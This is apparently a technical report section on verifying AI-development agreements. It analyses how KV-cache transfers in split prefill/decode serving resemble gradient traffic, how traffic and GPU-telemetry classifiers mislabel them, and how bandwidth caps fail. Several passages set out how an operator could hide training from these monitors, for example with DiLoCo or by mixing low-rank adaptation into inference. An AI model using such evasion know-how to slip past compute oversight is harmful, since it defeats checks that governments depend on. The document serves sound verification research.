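The one-way pattern depends on each machine keeping its role. *Prefill-as-a-Service* notes that a cluster with only one kind of chip can reassign any machine between prefill and decode as demand shifts. A machine that sends 10 GB of cache in the morning and receives 10 GB in the afternoon has a daily ratio of 0. Its hourly ratios would be +1 when sending and −1 when receiving, so short windows solve this problem as long as role changes are rare. vLLM is phasing out a setting that left the role open, and its guide now has operators configure each instance as a producer or a consumer of cache.

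Shared cache stores are harder to deal with, because the prefill node also receives the old part of the cache. In traces that Wu and colleagues collected, the longest agent sessions averaged 157 turns, with a context of 32,721 tokens, of which 429 were new. About 98.7% of the cache therefore came from storage.

If a share h of the cache arrives through the same meter that records the outgoing transfer, the prefill node's score is (1 − h) ÷ (1 + h). The score is 0.33 when half of the cache is reused and 0.007 when 98.7% is reused. A verifier could not distinguish the lower score from that of an all-reduce. Mooncake keeps old caches in the memory of the serving machines, so reused cache can arrive over the same main network that carries the outgoing transfers. PegaFlow, a store described by vLLM, also lets machines read cache blocks from each other's memory. If prefill nodes read from other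 prefill nodes, the machines no longer divide into two groups with transfers only between them.

Where the store has its own network, as in DeepSeek's test cluster, the incoming cache usually does not cross the network that connects the GPUs. DualPath sends some stored caches over the GPU network by loading them into decode nodes and forwarding them to the prefill nodes. It does this because the usual design overloads the prefill nodes' storage connections and leaves those of the decode nodes mostly idle. Each prefill node then needs to return only the cache for the new tokens.

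The table shows a prefill node's traffic on the network between GPUs, as a share of the full cache, calculated from the averages of those agent sessions.

| How the old cache reaches the prefill node | Sent | Received | Direction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a separate storage network | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Over the same network as the outgoing transfer | 100% | 98.7% | 0.007 |
| Through the decode node | 1.3% | 98.7% | −0.97 |
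| Half over the storage network, half through decode nodes | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.01 |

When a prefill node receives the old cache through a decode node, its ratio of bytes sent to bytes received resembles a decode node's. If half the old cache comes that way and half comes directly from storage, the prefill node sends about as much as it receives, like a member of an all-reduce. DeepSeek used two prefill nodes and four decode nodes for its 660-billion-parameter model. If all six loaded equal amounts from storage, the prefill nodes would receive more than they sent and score about −0.32.

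An honest operator has good reason to use DualPath, which raised throughput by up to 87% in batch processing and by 96% on average in online serving. Expert traffic, which the table leaves out, would pull all the ratios closer to 0. DualPath also copies data between a GPU and its own server's memory through the network card. A counter on the card might include those bytes even though they never reach a switch, so the same machine could have different ratios depending on where the verifier measures.

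In a conversation with several turns, cache can also flow from the decode node back to the prefill node. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major serving engines have no channel for this. Without one, the prefill node has to recompute the cache for the model's earlier answers, or load it from a separate store, although the decode node already holds it.

vLLM's guide, however, documents an optional two-way mode. After each turn, the decode node keeps the conversation's cache for up to 480 seconds. When the next turn begins, the prefill node reads the cache back, provided that it covers at least 64 tokens, and computes only the new part. The decode node then reads the addition. For a coding agent with a context of 66,700 tokens and 1,100 new ones, a prefill node that had kept nothing would receive 65,600 tokens' worth of cache and send 1,100, for a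 ratio of −0.97. The mode is off by default and needs a proxy that tracks each conversation.

Li and colleagues propose avoiding the transfer instead. Their system can process a follow-up message on the decode node that holds the earlier cache. In a test with 200 requests in the batch, processing 1,024 new tokens this way slowed other users' answers by about 2%, compared with 48% for a new prompt of the same length. With this routing, the first turn of a session causes a normal transfer and later turns may cause none, so a verifier would see fewer transfers but no reversal in their direction.

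When an agent session moves to another decode node between turns, the prefill side sends the cache again, so only the receiver changes. Ojewale also mentions Llumnix, a system that moves running requests between decode instances. In that case, one decode node sends the cache to another.

These exceptions make a ratio near 0 weak evidence of training. A ratio near +1 or −1 is better evidence against ordinary gradient exchange, but other one-way transfers can produce it too.

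### Weights and checkpoints

Before a machine can serve a model, it must load the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw this as a large spike at the start of their inference runs and note that, unlike training traffic, it goes in only one direction. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes 140 GB, as much as the caches of 52 prompts with 8,192 tokens each. While loading, a server scores near −1, like a decode node. Unlike a cache transfer, though, a weight transfer is the same size each time, usually comes from storage, and happens when a machine starts or changes models instead of with every request.

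Training jobs save checkpoints, copies of the model's state that let the job resume after a failure. Wu and colleagues mention checkpoints of several terabytes. Training machines mostly send data during a save, so if traffic is measured over a short window, their ratio of bytes sent to bytes received could match that of prefill nodes.

Over a longer window, the effect almost disappears. If 32 GPUs split a one-terabyte checkpoint evenly, each sends about 31 GB. In an hour of 10-second steps, each also exchanges 3,150 GB of gradients in each direction, so the ratio is only 0.005. Checkpoints would have a larger effect if the GPUs exchanged gradients less often.

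Many sites keep these flows off the network between GPUs. Wu and colleagues describe a standard NVIDIA design in which each GPU has its own card for that network, and each server has a separate card for storage. Datasets, checkpoints and stored KV caches all use the storage card. A verifier who meters only the GPU network would therefore miss all three, and metering only storage would show them mixed together.

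### Reinforcement learning: cache transfers inside a training job

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollout, is ordinary inference. Some developers run rollout and weight updates on separate GPUs, so they must send the new weights to the rollout machines after each training step.

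Licker and colleagues built a system that sends updated weights from training GPUs to inference GPUs. In a test with Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters, 256 training GPUs sent the weights to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. Older methods took 10 to 100 seconds because they first collected the weights on one training GPU, whose network card became the bottleneck.

This transfer closely resembles split serving because data moves only one way, from one group of machines to another, by RDMA writes. At one byte per parameter, each copy of the model takes about a terabyte. The 128 GPUs probably held four copies, since the system spread each copy's experts over 32 GPUs. Each GPU would then have received about 31 GB, which is as much as the 70-billion-parameter model's cache for 95,000 tokens.

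Weight transfers differ from cache transfers in their sizes and in which machines exchange data. At the start of the job, the software calculates which training GPU will send which parameters to which inference GPU, and it repeats that fixed schedule after every step. The sizes of cache transfers, and the machines they run between, vary with the requests. A serving site also has little reason to replace the weights on all its machines every few minutes.

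The rollout machines can also produce real cache transfers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, describes rollouts with separate prefill and decode instances and a shared cache store. *Prorsa* (2026) examines split serving specifically for training agents. DeepSeek's agent traces in the DualPath study also came from reinforcement learning, so they describe part of a training job as well as an agent service.

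Prefill and decode also interfere with each other in rollouts. In one interval that *PEARL* (2026) measured on shared GPUs, prefill processed 97% of the tokens in 26% of the time, and decode took the rest of the time to process the other 3%.

A verifier could therefore identify every cache transfer correctly and still miss that the site is training a model. In one experiment, *PEARL* used up to 32 GPUs for rollouts and 8 for training, so up to four in five GPUs were doing inference. If the rollout GPUs used split serving, their traffic could look exactly like that of a commercial service. Only the other eight would exchange gradients, and eight GPUs might all fit in one server, which would keep that exchange off the network between servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their bandwidth limits may not work against reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference.

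When rollout and training happen at the same site, the regular delivery of new weights is a useful warning sign. If the operator updates the weights at another site, the rollout site periodically receives a new model, sends back mostly text at a few bytes per token, and carries no gradient traffic. Whether such a site is training depends on how the agreement defines training and cannot be determined from the direction of its traffic.

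## How a classifier built for training would label cache transfers

At a busy site, a log of network flows can grow by thousands of entries per second, so a verifier would need software to label the traffic. Cloud companies already run such software on clusters that train models, and it works very well there. But its developers were able to assume that the heavy traffic on those clusters came from training, while a verifier has to find out whether it did.

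### How LLMPrism labels a training job

LLMPrism has run since October 2024 on a large Huawei Cloud platform for training language models. Engineers use it to find out why a job is slow. They cannot look inside their customers' jobs, so the software works from flow records:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange traffic, directly or through other GPUs, and treats each group as one training job.
2. For each pair of GPUs, it divides the flows into training steps by change-point detection, a statistical method that marks the moments when a series starts to behave differently. A long pause after a run of closely spaced flows is such a moment.
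3. It compares the sizes of the flows within each step. If all flows between two GPUs have the same size, it labels the pair "pipeline." Otherwise it labels the pair "data parallel."
4. It joins GPUs that share data-parallel pairs into connected groups. If two members of a group have a pipeline label between them, it changes that label to data parallel.

These rules fit how training works. Every micro-batch normally contains the same number of tokens, so all messages between two pipeline stages have the same size. Gradient traffic comes in several sizes because the software exchanges the gradients for different parts of the model separately. The correction works because all members of a data-parallel group hold the same layers and have no activations to pass to each other, so a pipeline label inside such a group must be a mistake.

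In tests, LLMPrism found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled 100% of the pairs correctly. With only one minute of data and no correction, it labeled 96% correctly. It also reconstructed each job's timeline to within 0.3%, or 30 milliseconds for a 10-second training step.

These results show that LLMPrism can tell two kinds of training traffic apart, but it has no label for other traffic. At a site that only serves models, every label would be wrong, however accurate the software is on training jobs. The missing label is harmless on a training platform, where the engineers already know what the machines are doing.

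*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that relies on the same assumption. Alibaba Cloud uses it to find network failures in a training service with more than 40,000 GPUs. The tool looks for periodic bursts of traffic at each network card, typically about 30 seconds apart, and uses them to infer which network paths a job depends on. In six months it found 4,816 failures, and 98.2% of its reports were correct. This is good evidence that the rhythm of training is visible in real networks, but the tool was not used to distinguish training from other jobs. It would probably find no clear pattern in cache transfers without a regular rhythm, whereas LLMPrism would still assign its labels to them.

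### The rules applied to cache transfers

An invented log shows what those labels might be. Applying the rules by hand only approximates what the deployed software would do, because it may filter or combine records first.

The log covers a service with two prefill nodes, P1 and P2, and two decode nodes, D1 and D2, each with one network address. They run the dense 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, whose KV cache takes 4,096 bytes per token in each of 80 layers. The prefill nodes send the cache layer by layer, and the log contains one record for each layer of each prompt's cache. Real software can divide transfers similarly. *The DMA Streaming Framework* (2026) reports a small demonstration between two cloud servers in which the sender cuts each cache into chunks and marks every chunk with its layer number.

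When a prefill node processes two prompts in one batch, it sends both prompts' data for the first layer, then both for the second, and so on, so two flow sizes alternate.

| Start (seconds) | Link | Prompt lengths (not in the log) | Records | Size of each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | P1 → D1 | 8,192 tokens | 80 | 33.6 MB |
| 0.5 | P2 → D2 | 2,048 and 4,096 tokens | 160 | 8.4 or 16.8 MB |
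| 2.2 | P1 → D2 | 1,024 and 6,144 tokens | 160 | 4.2 or 25.2 MB |
| 2.9 | P2 → D1 | 3,072 and 5,120 tokens | 160 | 12.6 or 21.0 MB |
| 6.0 | P1 → D1 | 4,096 tokens | 80 | 16.8 MB |

Both prefill nodes send to both decode nodes, so LLMPrism would treat all four machines as one training job. The link from P1 to D1 is busy for a second, idle for five seconds and then busy again, so change-point detection would divide its flows into two steps. The other three links have one step each.

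On the link from P1 to D1, all flows within a step have the same size, so the pair gets the pipeline label. The size changes from 33.6 to 16.8 MB between the two steps, but the rule compares only flows in the same step. The other three links each carry flows of two sizes in one step, so those pairs get the data-parallel label.

Data-parallel labels connect P1 to D2, D2 to P2, and P2 to D1, which puts all four machines in one group. LLMPrism's correction would therefore change the label between P1 and D1, the only one that differs, to data parallel as well. A verifier who trusted the output would conclude that four copies of a model were exchanging gradients, although the site had only answered eight prompts.

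The label can also spread across a larger service. Suppose three-quarters of the 48 possible pairs in Ojewale's simulated cluster, chosen at random, carry mixed sizes. Each decode instance can receive from 4 prefill instances, so the chance that it belongs to no mixed-size pair is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. The data-parallel group would nearly always include all 16 instances, and the correction would relabel the remaining 12 pairs.

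### How load and software change the label

If the decode nodes pull each cache in one piece and the log has one record per transfer, the label depends on how busy the service is. A single transfer between two long pauses, as might happen at night, has only one size, so the classifier labels the pair as pipeline training. When several prompts of different lengths follow each other closely, as might happen during the day, it labels the same pair as data-parallel training.

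The transfer software can also affect the label. In Perplexity's system, as Licker and colleagues describe it, the prefill node writes the pages of the cache and then a separate block of data called the tail context. If the log records this block as its own flow, and the block differs in size from the pages, even a single prompt produces two sizes, and the classifier labels the traffic data-parallel. Prefix reuse can also cause two prompts of the same length to produce transfers of different sizes.

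A stricter size rule would not solve the problem. Each flow in the last burst of the invented log is exactly 16,777,216 bytes, the same size as the pipeline messages in the earlier training example, where eight GPUs share the activations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. Such matches are likely because engineers often choose powers of two for model dimensions and training sequence lengths.

### What would expose the error

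The same flow records are enough to reject the data-parallel label in this case. The clearest sign is that almost all the data flows one way. P1 sends 6.4 GB and P2 sends 4.7 GB to D1 and D2, which send almost nothing back. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) describes collective operations in training as commonly symmetrical and synchronous, meaning that all participants have the same amount of data to send and start at about the same time. The four machines in the log meet neither condition.

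Data in a ring all-reduce can flow only one way between two neighbors, as it does in a cache transfer, so the verifier has to add up the bytes for each machine, not for each pair. The direction ratio, which counts a machine's total traffic, distinguishes the all-reduce from cache transfers unless the prefill nodes also load old caches over the same network.

Irregular timing is another sign that traffic does not come from training. The two bursts from P1 to D1 last 1 second and 0.5 seconds. If requests arrive independently, the gaps between bursts typically vary by about as much as their average length, while training steps are much more regular. LLMPrism already reconstructs the timeline, so a developer could add a rule that rejects jobs whose step lengths vary too much. The rule would need enough data to measure this variation. It might also fail to reject traffic from a prefill node that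 works through a long queue in equal chunks.

Changing partners are a weaker sign at a small site, because the four links in the log form the loop P1–D1–P2–D2, which is also the shape of a four-member ring all-reduce. Ojewale's cluster looks less like training. Each of its 4 prefill instances can have 12 partners and each of its 12 decode instances can have 4, whereas every member of a data-parallel ring has two. Li and colleagues found that for dense models, how engineers divide the work determines which GPUs exchange data. A verifier could therefore check whether any sensible division would produce the observed links.

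### Classifiers that read the chip

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers classify large workloads on behalf of regulators. Six providers told the researchers that they often already collect suitable data, which can include power consumption and network use between nodes. The researchers expected the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with typical patterns of internal communication and little outside traffic. A large service that splits prefill and decode can share several of these features, since it also uses many chips and a fast internal network and exchanges little data with the outside.

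Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built and tested a classifier of this kind. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report, taken once per second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server

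The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, using 30-second stretches of data. It wrongly labeled 3.06% of the non-training stretches as training. A day has 2,880 stretches, so a GPU that never trained would cause about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were spread evenly.

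Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, including 352 of inference, but all of them were on single machines with at most eight GPUs. They name inference serving for multiple users as a gap. No run used split serving, so the classifier had no examples of how a cache transfer between servers affects the readings.

The classifier had no network counters. A cache transfer from GPU memory to a network card should raise the PCIe reading, but that reading does not show where the data goes. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic from sharded training. None of the nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier must have detected this traffic indirectly, for example through the traffic's effect on power draw or processor use.

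Another experiment by Rahman and Tajdari suggests that split serving could make classification harder. Workloads differ in how many calculations they require for each byte read from memory, a ratio called arithmetic intensity. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tested, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed limited by memory speed. A GPU on a shared server alternates between prefill and decode, but a prefill GPU in a split service can spend the whole day on work whose arithmetic intensity resembles that of training.

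The classifier uses this ratio along with patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power. Those patterns might separate prefill from training, but only a test on real prefill nodes could show whether they do.

### Why high accuracy may not extend to a new workload

A random forest learns boundaries between the examples in its training data. It must still assign a new type of work one of the known labels, depending on which side of a boundary the measurements fall. The usual tests cannot reveal this problem because the recordings they hold back come from the same collection as the training recordings.

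If a classifier is 98% accurate on known workloads, and half of the work at a site belongs to a type missing from the classifier's data, its overall accuracy there could be anywhere from 49% to 99%. The known half contributes 49 percentage points, and the other half adds between 0 and 50, depending on how accurately the classifier labels the missing type.

Measurements of a GPU's electric current show that the range can be nearly this wide in practice. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A random forest separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The most recognizable part of training was the weight update. All the inference examples were passes similar to prefill,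 and none included decode.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, then applied several classifiers to new recordings from an H200 running a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters.

| Classifier | Share of prefill flagged as training |
|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's original version | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's version with added examples of disguised training | 100% |
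| Kimpson's replica of their design, built on separate recordings | 100% |
| Kimpson's classifier with this prefill in its data | 4% |

The original version was no safer to use, because it raised few false alarms on prefill but missed every stretch of a training run that shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson points out that a verifier could not have known from the two published versions which result to expect.

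Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples resembled prefill, so it was not an entirely new category for these classifiers. A different model and setup were apparently enough to change the result completely. Differences in sampling rate and filtering between the two experiments may explain part of the failure. A verifier would face similar differences between the laboratory and a real site.

Testing a classifier on workloads left out of its training data helps if the missing type resembles something in the data. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on all but one of the ordinary workloads at a time, and it averaged 97.6% accuracy on the one left out. It also worked well on types of GPU absent from its training data. But its detection rate for unfamiliar ways of disguising training varied widely, so an average over left-out types is a poor guide to how it will do on a new one. It caught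 59% of the cases that kept the GPU's load low, but only 43% of those in which the operator knew how the classifier worked and mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small add-on to a model.

Heim and colleagues warned of this in 2024. They noted that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. They wrote that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. They also expected the traces of training to change as developers adopted new methods. Split serving, which became common after they wrote, is a similar change in inference.

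In Kimpson's own method, a verifier records only the work that the operator has declared, and the software flags anything that looks different instead of choosing between known categories. An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, which may or may not be training. When the recordings left out prefill, the method flagged 100% of it. Once they included prefill, it flagged 1 of 170 stretches, but it had learned from those same stretches. If the recordings omit a declared workload, the verifier at least notices, because the alarms start as soon as the site runs it.

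But the method can also fail silently. In one test, the software had learned only from decode recordings, but Kimpson set the alarm threshold using recordings of both decode and idle time. The idle recordings scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of real training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms. These results come from the current of one GPU, not from network traffic, but a verifier could make the same mistake with cache transfers by raising a threshold until honest transfers stop triggering it, without checking that training still does.

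### Likely confusions

More detailed records rule out some mistakes, but not all. The table is based on byte counters that combine sent and received data. If the counters separate the two, the ratio of sent to received data rules out several of the confusions in the first two rows. Checking whether the bytes match the prompts that the site processed still requires the operator's request logs.

| What the verifier sees | Serving that can look like training | Training that can look like cache transfers | Most useful remaining clue |
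|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes only (totals per machine over hours) | Prefill of a dense model with long prompts; agent sessions that resend their whole cache | Gradient exchange with large batches or compressed gradients | Far more traffic than the declared model's cache could cause |
| Bytes and timing (frequent counter readings) | A prefill node that works through a queue in equal chunks; a large, steady service read every 15 seconds | Gradients exchanged once every several hundred steps, each burst as large as a long prompt's cache | Bursts of the same size at fixed intervals |
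| Full flow records (each transfer's source, destination, start, size and duration) | One prefill node and one decode node exchanging equal, layer-sized flows; prefill nodes that also load old caches over the same network | One-way delivery of new weights during reinforcement learning; gradients mixed with one-way padding | Irregular gaps and changing partners point to serving; a fixed schedule with repeated sizes points to training |

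## What cache transfers do to proposed bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap can make large-scale training impractical without requiring a verifier to label traffic. A device at the edge of each pod limits all traffic in and out to a low rate. Prompts and answers fit within the cap, but gradients would take too long to transfer for a large training run. The verifier inspects the cabling and the device, and doesn't need to see code, weights or users' text.

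Three proposals give numbers for the cap, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

### A cap sized for text

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare the bandwidth a pod of GPUs needs for training and for serving. They set the pod size at 128 H100 GPUs, the number used per copy of the model in training Llama 3.1 405B. At 16 bits per number, the gradients come to about 810 GB. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB per second. A serving pod of the same size reads about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, the prompts come to 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic.

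Some training methods need far less bandwidth, however. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every pod starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data. The pods then average the changes they have made to the weights, and all of them continue from the result. With compression, the average traffic of each pod in each direction is:

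Bytes per second = gradient bytes ÷ (compression factor × steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The evidence that models still learn well with less frequent or compressed exchanges comes mostly from small models. Scher and Thiergart cite a 150-million-parameter model that did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harm, but only in fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained.

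In their example, they assume a factor of 100 from each source, which reduces the 131 GB per second to 13.1 MB per second. They want even this run to take about 100 times as long as it otherwise would, so they suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second (Mbps), or 125 KB per second, in each direction. Loading the model's weights through such a link would take 75 days, so a switch would have to open the pod to full-speed traffic occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

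A 1 Mbps cap would limit a pipeline that spreads one very deep model over 128 pods to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. The real Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart call the 1 Mbps figure illustrative, and it leaves little room even for text.

### The prototype

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap using four A100 GPUs on two servers connected by a 100-gigabit link. Serving Llama 2 70B on one server produced an average of about 10 KB per second of traffic between the two. Image generation reached about 700 KB per second, and video generation stayed lower because each clip takes longer to compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a small mixture-of-experts model averaged between 1 and 3 GB per second.

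The gap was so wide that the researchers could set a limit of 1 MB per second and an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. They then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, exchanging updates once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, sent in occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second. The spikes still stood out against the low serving traffic, and the alert rule caught them.

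This is good evidence that a simple monitor can catch DiLoCo on a quiet network. The prototype's software ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the readings, but a tamper-resistant device could prevent that. A more basic limitation is that the tests did not split serving between servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list KV caching among the optimizations they left out.

### A higher cap with random routing

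Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) in each direction for a pod of 72 GPUs, averaged over a minute. The higher figure leaves room for images, which could bring a busy pod's incoming traffic to 30 to 60 MB per second. Two other rules make up for the looser cap:

- Each pod has only enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. To train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion parameters, the operator would have to spread each copy over at least 16 pods.
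- Data can enter a pod only through a router that picks the pod at random. A pod holding one stage of a training pipeline therefore cannot send its results to the pod holding the next stage, except by luck.

Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as long as it would without the restrictions. In words, its formula is:

Slowdown = uncapped tokens per second × 2 × (stages − 1) × bytes per token at each boundary ÷ (share of pods holding the right stage × cap)

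An uncapped pod would process 12,000 tokens per second. With 16 stages, 8,192 bytes per token after compression, a one-in-16 chance of reaching the right pod, and a cap of 125 MB per second, the formula gives 377.

Lucid sells verification technology, and its figure comes from an appendix generated by Anthropic's model Claude. The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the assumptions. The appendix gives a floor of about 140 if two unproven techniques for shrinking pipeline traffic both work. The floor drops to about 25 if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router, so the design has auditors reshuffle the pods. The appendix does not cover training models small enough to fit in one pod.

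The design also has not been tested under realistic conditions. Lucid Computing plans to test it at a partner's cluster because its own test site, as described in its *ai infra field guide*, is a single cabinet with no training network.

### The traffic the caps leave out

All three proposals assume that little besides requests and answers crosses the boundary. Lucid's appendix states this assumption explicitly for its reference pod. If an operator puts prefill and decode in different pods, the KV cache has to cross too. *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured 60 Gbps of cache from one eight-GPU instance of the dense model MiniMax-M2.5. The table compares this rate with each cap and lists the time needed to send the 2.68 GB cache of an 8,192-token prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model.

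| Proposal | Cap | How far 60 Gbps exceeds it | Time to send 2.68 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 Mbps | 60,000 times | 6 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB per second (8 Mbps) | 7,500 times | 45 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 1 Gbps | 60 times | 21 seconds |

The problem is larger than even the last row shows, because a 72-GPU pod has room for nine such instances. When NVIDIA's test deployment fell back to TCP, it moved caches at about 100 MB per second and took 98 seconds to produce the first token. Lucid would allow an entire pod only slightly more bandwidth than that.

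A bandwidth cap high enough to allow KV-cache transfers would also allow the low-communication training run. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each prompt token takes about 2 bytes as text but 516,096 bytes as KV cache, so a pod that reads 40,000 tokens per second would send 20.6 GB of cache per second. Ordinary gradient traffic would then be about 6 times serving traffic, instead of 1.5 million times. The low-communication run would send 13.1 MB per second, less than a thousandth of serving traffic.

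The prototype would have had the same problem with split serving. Two 4,096-token prompts to Llama 2 70B within an hour would have set off its 2 GB alert. The DiLoCo spikes, which stood out clearly in the test, equal the cache traffic from prefilling about 1,500 tokens per second on the 8-billion-parameter model, and one A100 at half its peak speed could prefill about six times as many. Sarbakysh and Moskvin let an operator with unusual bandwidth needs negotiate a higher threshold, but one high enough for split serving would probably be above those spikes.

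In Lucid's design, the slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so raising the cap to 60 Gbps reduces the slowdown factor from 350 to about 6. Lucid Computing estimates that a hidden fleet of 10,000 pods would need about four years for its reference training run under the original cap. Under the 60 Gbps cap, the same fleet would need less than a month, and 1,000 pods would need about eight months. At 540 Gbps, enough for nine instances, the calculated factor is below 1, so the cap no longer slows training.

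### Keeping both phases in one pod

If prefill and decode share a pod, cache transfers stay inside it and the cap doesn't affect them. Even a single server can be large enough for both phases. In the AMD test that vLLM describes, a service split across eight GPUs met both latency limits for more than twice as many requests as two ordinary instances on the same GPUs, which met them for only 30 of 100. Pods of 72 or 128 GPUs should have plenty of room for both phases of most services, although agents often send prompts far longer than the 2,000 tokens used in the test.

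Some of the software for keeping cache transfers inside a pod already exists. NVIDIA's *Topology-Aware KV Transfer* describes an experimental setting that keeps each transfer within one rack or zone. In its strict mode, a request fails if no decode machine is available in the same rack or zone as the prefill machine, so the operator has to plan capacity separately for each one. In NVIDIA's example, a service with 60 prefill and 120 decode workers across two zones needs 30 prefill and 60 decode workers in each. A verifier would not have to trust this software, because the cap would limit any transfer that left the pod.

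The operator loses flexibility, because a pod that is short of prefill capacity cannot use another pod's spare capacity. If the chips are identical, the operator can still switch machines between prefill and decode within each pod. That isn't possible with chips built for one phase, such as NVIDIA's Rubin CPX for prefill or Groq's processors for decode. Every pod would need both kinds in a fixed ratio, regardless of which prompts arrived that day. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service*, connecting unlike chips at the speeds of a shared RDMA network also tends to require custom engineering.

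In its calculations, a poor ratio of prefill to decode capacity would leave the decode GPUs idle about 60% of the time. The 32 H200 GPUs doing all the prefill could handle 2.45 requests per second, while the 64 slower H20 GPUs doing all the decode could handle 6.25. Moving short prompts to some of the H20s raised the total to 3.24 requests per second, but chips that can only decode could not process those prompts.

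Lucid's random router would also add prefill work, because successive requests from an agent would usually land in different pods, without the cache from the previous step. Lucid assumes that users resend the full context and the new pod prefills it again. For the median coding-agent step described earlier, the new pod would process 66,700 tokens instead of 1,100, about 60 times as many. Lucid acknowledges in its footnotes that random routing is likely to hurt performance and calls for research on how much. An operator with many agent customers would have a strong case against the router, but a much weaker one against keeping prefill and decode in the same pod.

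Larger pods would ease most of these problems, but they would also allow larger training runs inside a pod, where the cap has no effect. One of Scher and Thiergart's 128-GPU pods could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B by itself, at less than 1% of the original speed. That is too slow for a frontier model, but the pod could still train a much smaller one.

An operator can also run prefill and decode on the same servers. For the 8,000-token prompts in NVIDIA's test, this would reduce output by 18% and increase the average wait between tokens from 17 to 29 milliseconds. A company would notice that loss, but it is a modest sacrifice for a verifiable agreement between rival governments.

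### Serving models with small caches

Hybrid models produce much less KV cache than dense ones, so the cap would not have to rise as far. The table applies Lucid's formula to four of the measured models, with the cap raised just enough for one eight-GPU prefill instance and then for a 72-GPU pod used only for prefill.

| Model and prompt length | Traffic of one instance | Slowdown that remains | Traffic of nine instances | Slowdown that remains |
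|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 (dense), 32K | 60 Gbps | 6 | 539 Gbps | None |
| Qwen3.5-397B (hybrid), 32K | 8.3 Gbps | 42 | 74 Gbps | 5 |
| Kimi Linear (hybrid), 128K | 4.9 Gbps | 72 | 44 Gbps | 8 |
| Ring-2.5-1T (hybrid), 128K | 1.5 Gbps | 240 | 13 Gbps | 27 |

The measurements come from H200 GPUs. Lucid's reference pod has newer, faster GB200s, which would produce cache more quickly and lower the slowdowns further.

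DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cache takes 890 bytes per token, comes closest to resolving the conflict. Lucid estimates that its reference pod can prefill up to 450,000 tokens per second. With a cache this small, the pod's traffic would be about 3.2 Gbps and the slowdown would be a factor of about 110. The 1 Mbps cap would still be too low. At 40,000 tokens per second, the cache would need 36 MB per second, which is 285 times the cap and almost three times what the low-communication training run needs.

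If the agreement required small caches, it would also limit which models an operator could serve. Developers choose the attention design before they train a model, so the owner of a dense model could not comply without substantial retraining, which the agreement might also restrict. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks it only by a factor of almost four. The verifier would also need a way to confirm which model the site was running.

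### High bandwidth in one direction

A cap could also take advantage of the mostly one-way flow of cache transfers, since gradient exchange needs both directions. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for what enters and leaves a pod, matched to its declared work. Applying this to split serving would give prefill pods a fast outgoing link and a slow incoming one, and decode pods the reverse. The slow links could still carry the text, since a pod needs about 85 KB per second for incoming prompts or 17 KB per second for outgoing answers.

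A prefill pod that secretly trained could send its gradients out at full speed, but it would have to wait for the combined result. In the low-communication example, the pod should exchange 8.1 GB of compressed data about every ten minutes. Receiving that much at 1 Mbps would take 18 hours, so the run would take about 100 times as long, as it would under the original cap. A pipeline would also stall, because its gradients have to travel back. Passing data through other pods would not help, since each of them is slow in one direction.

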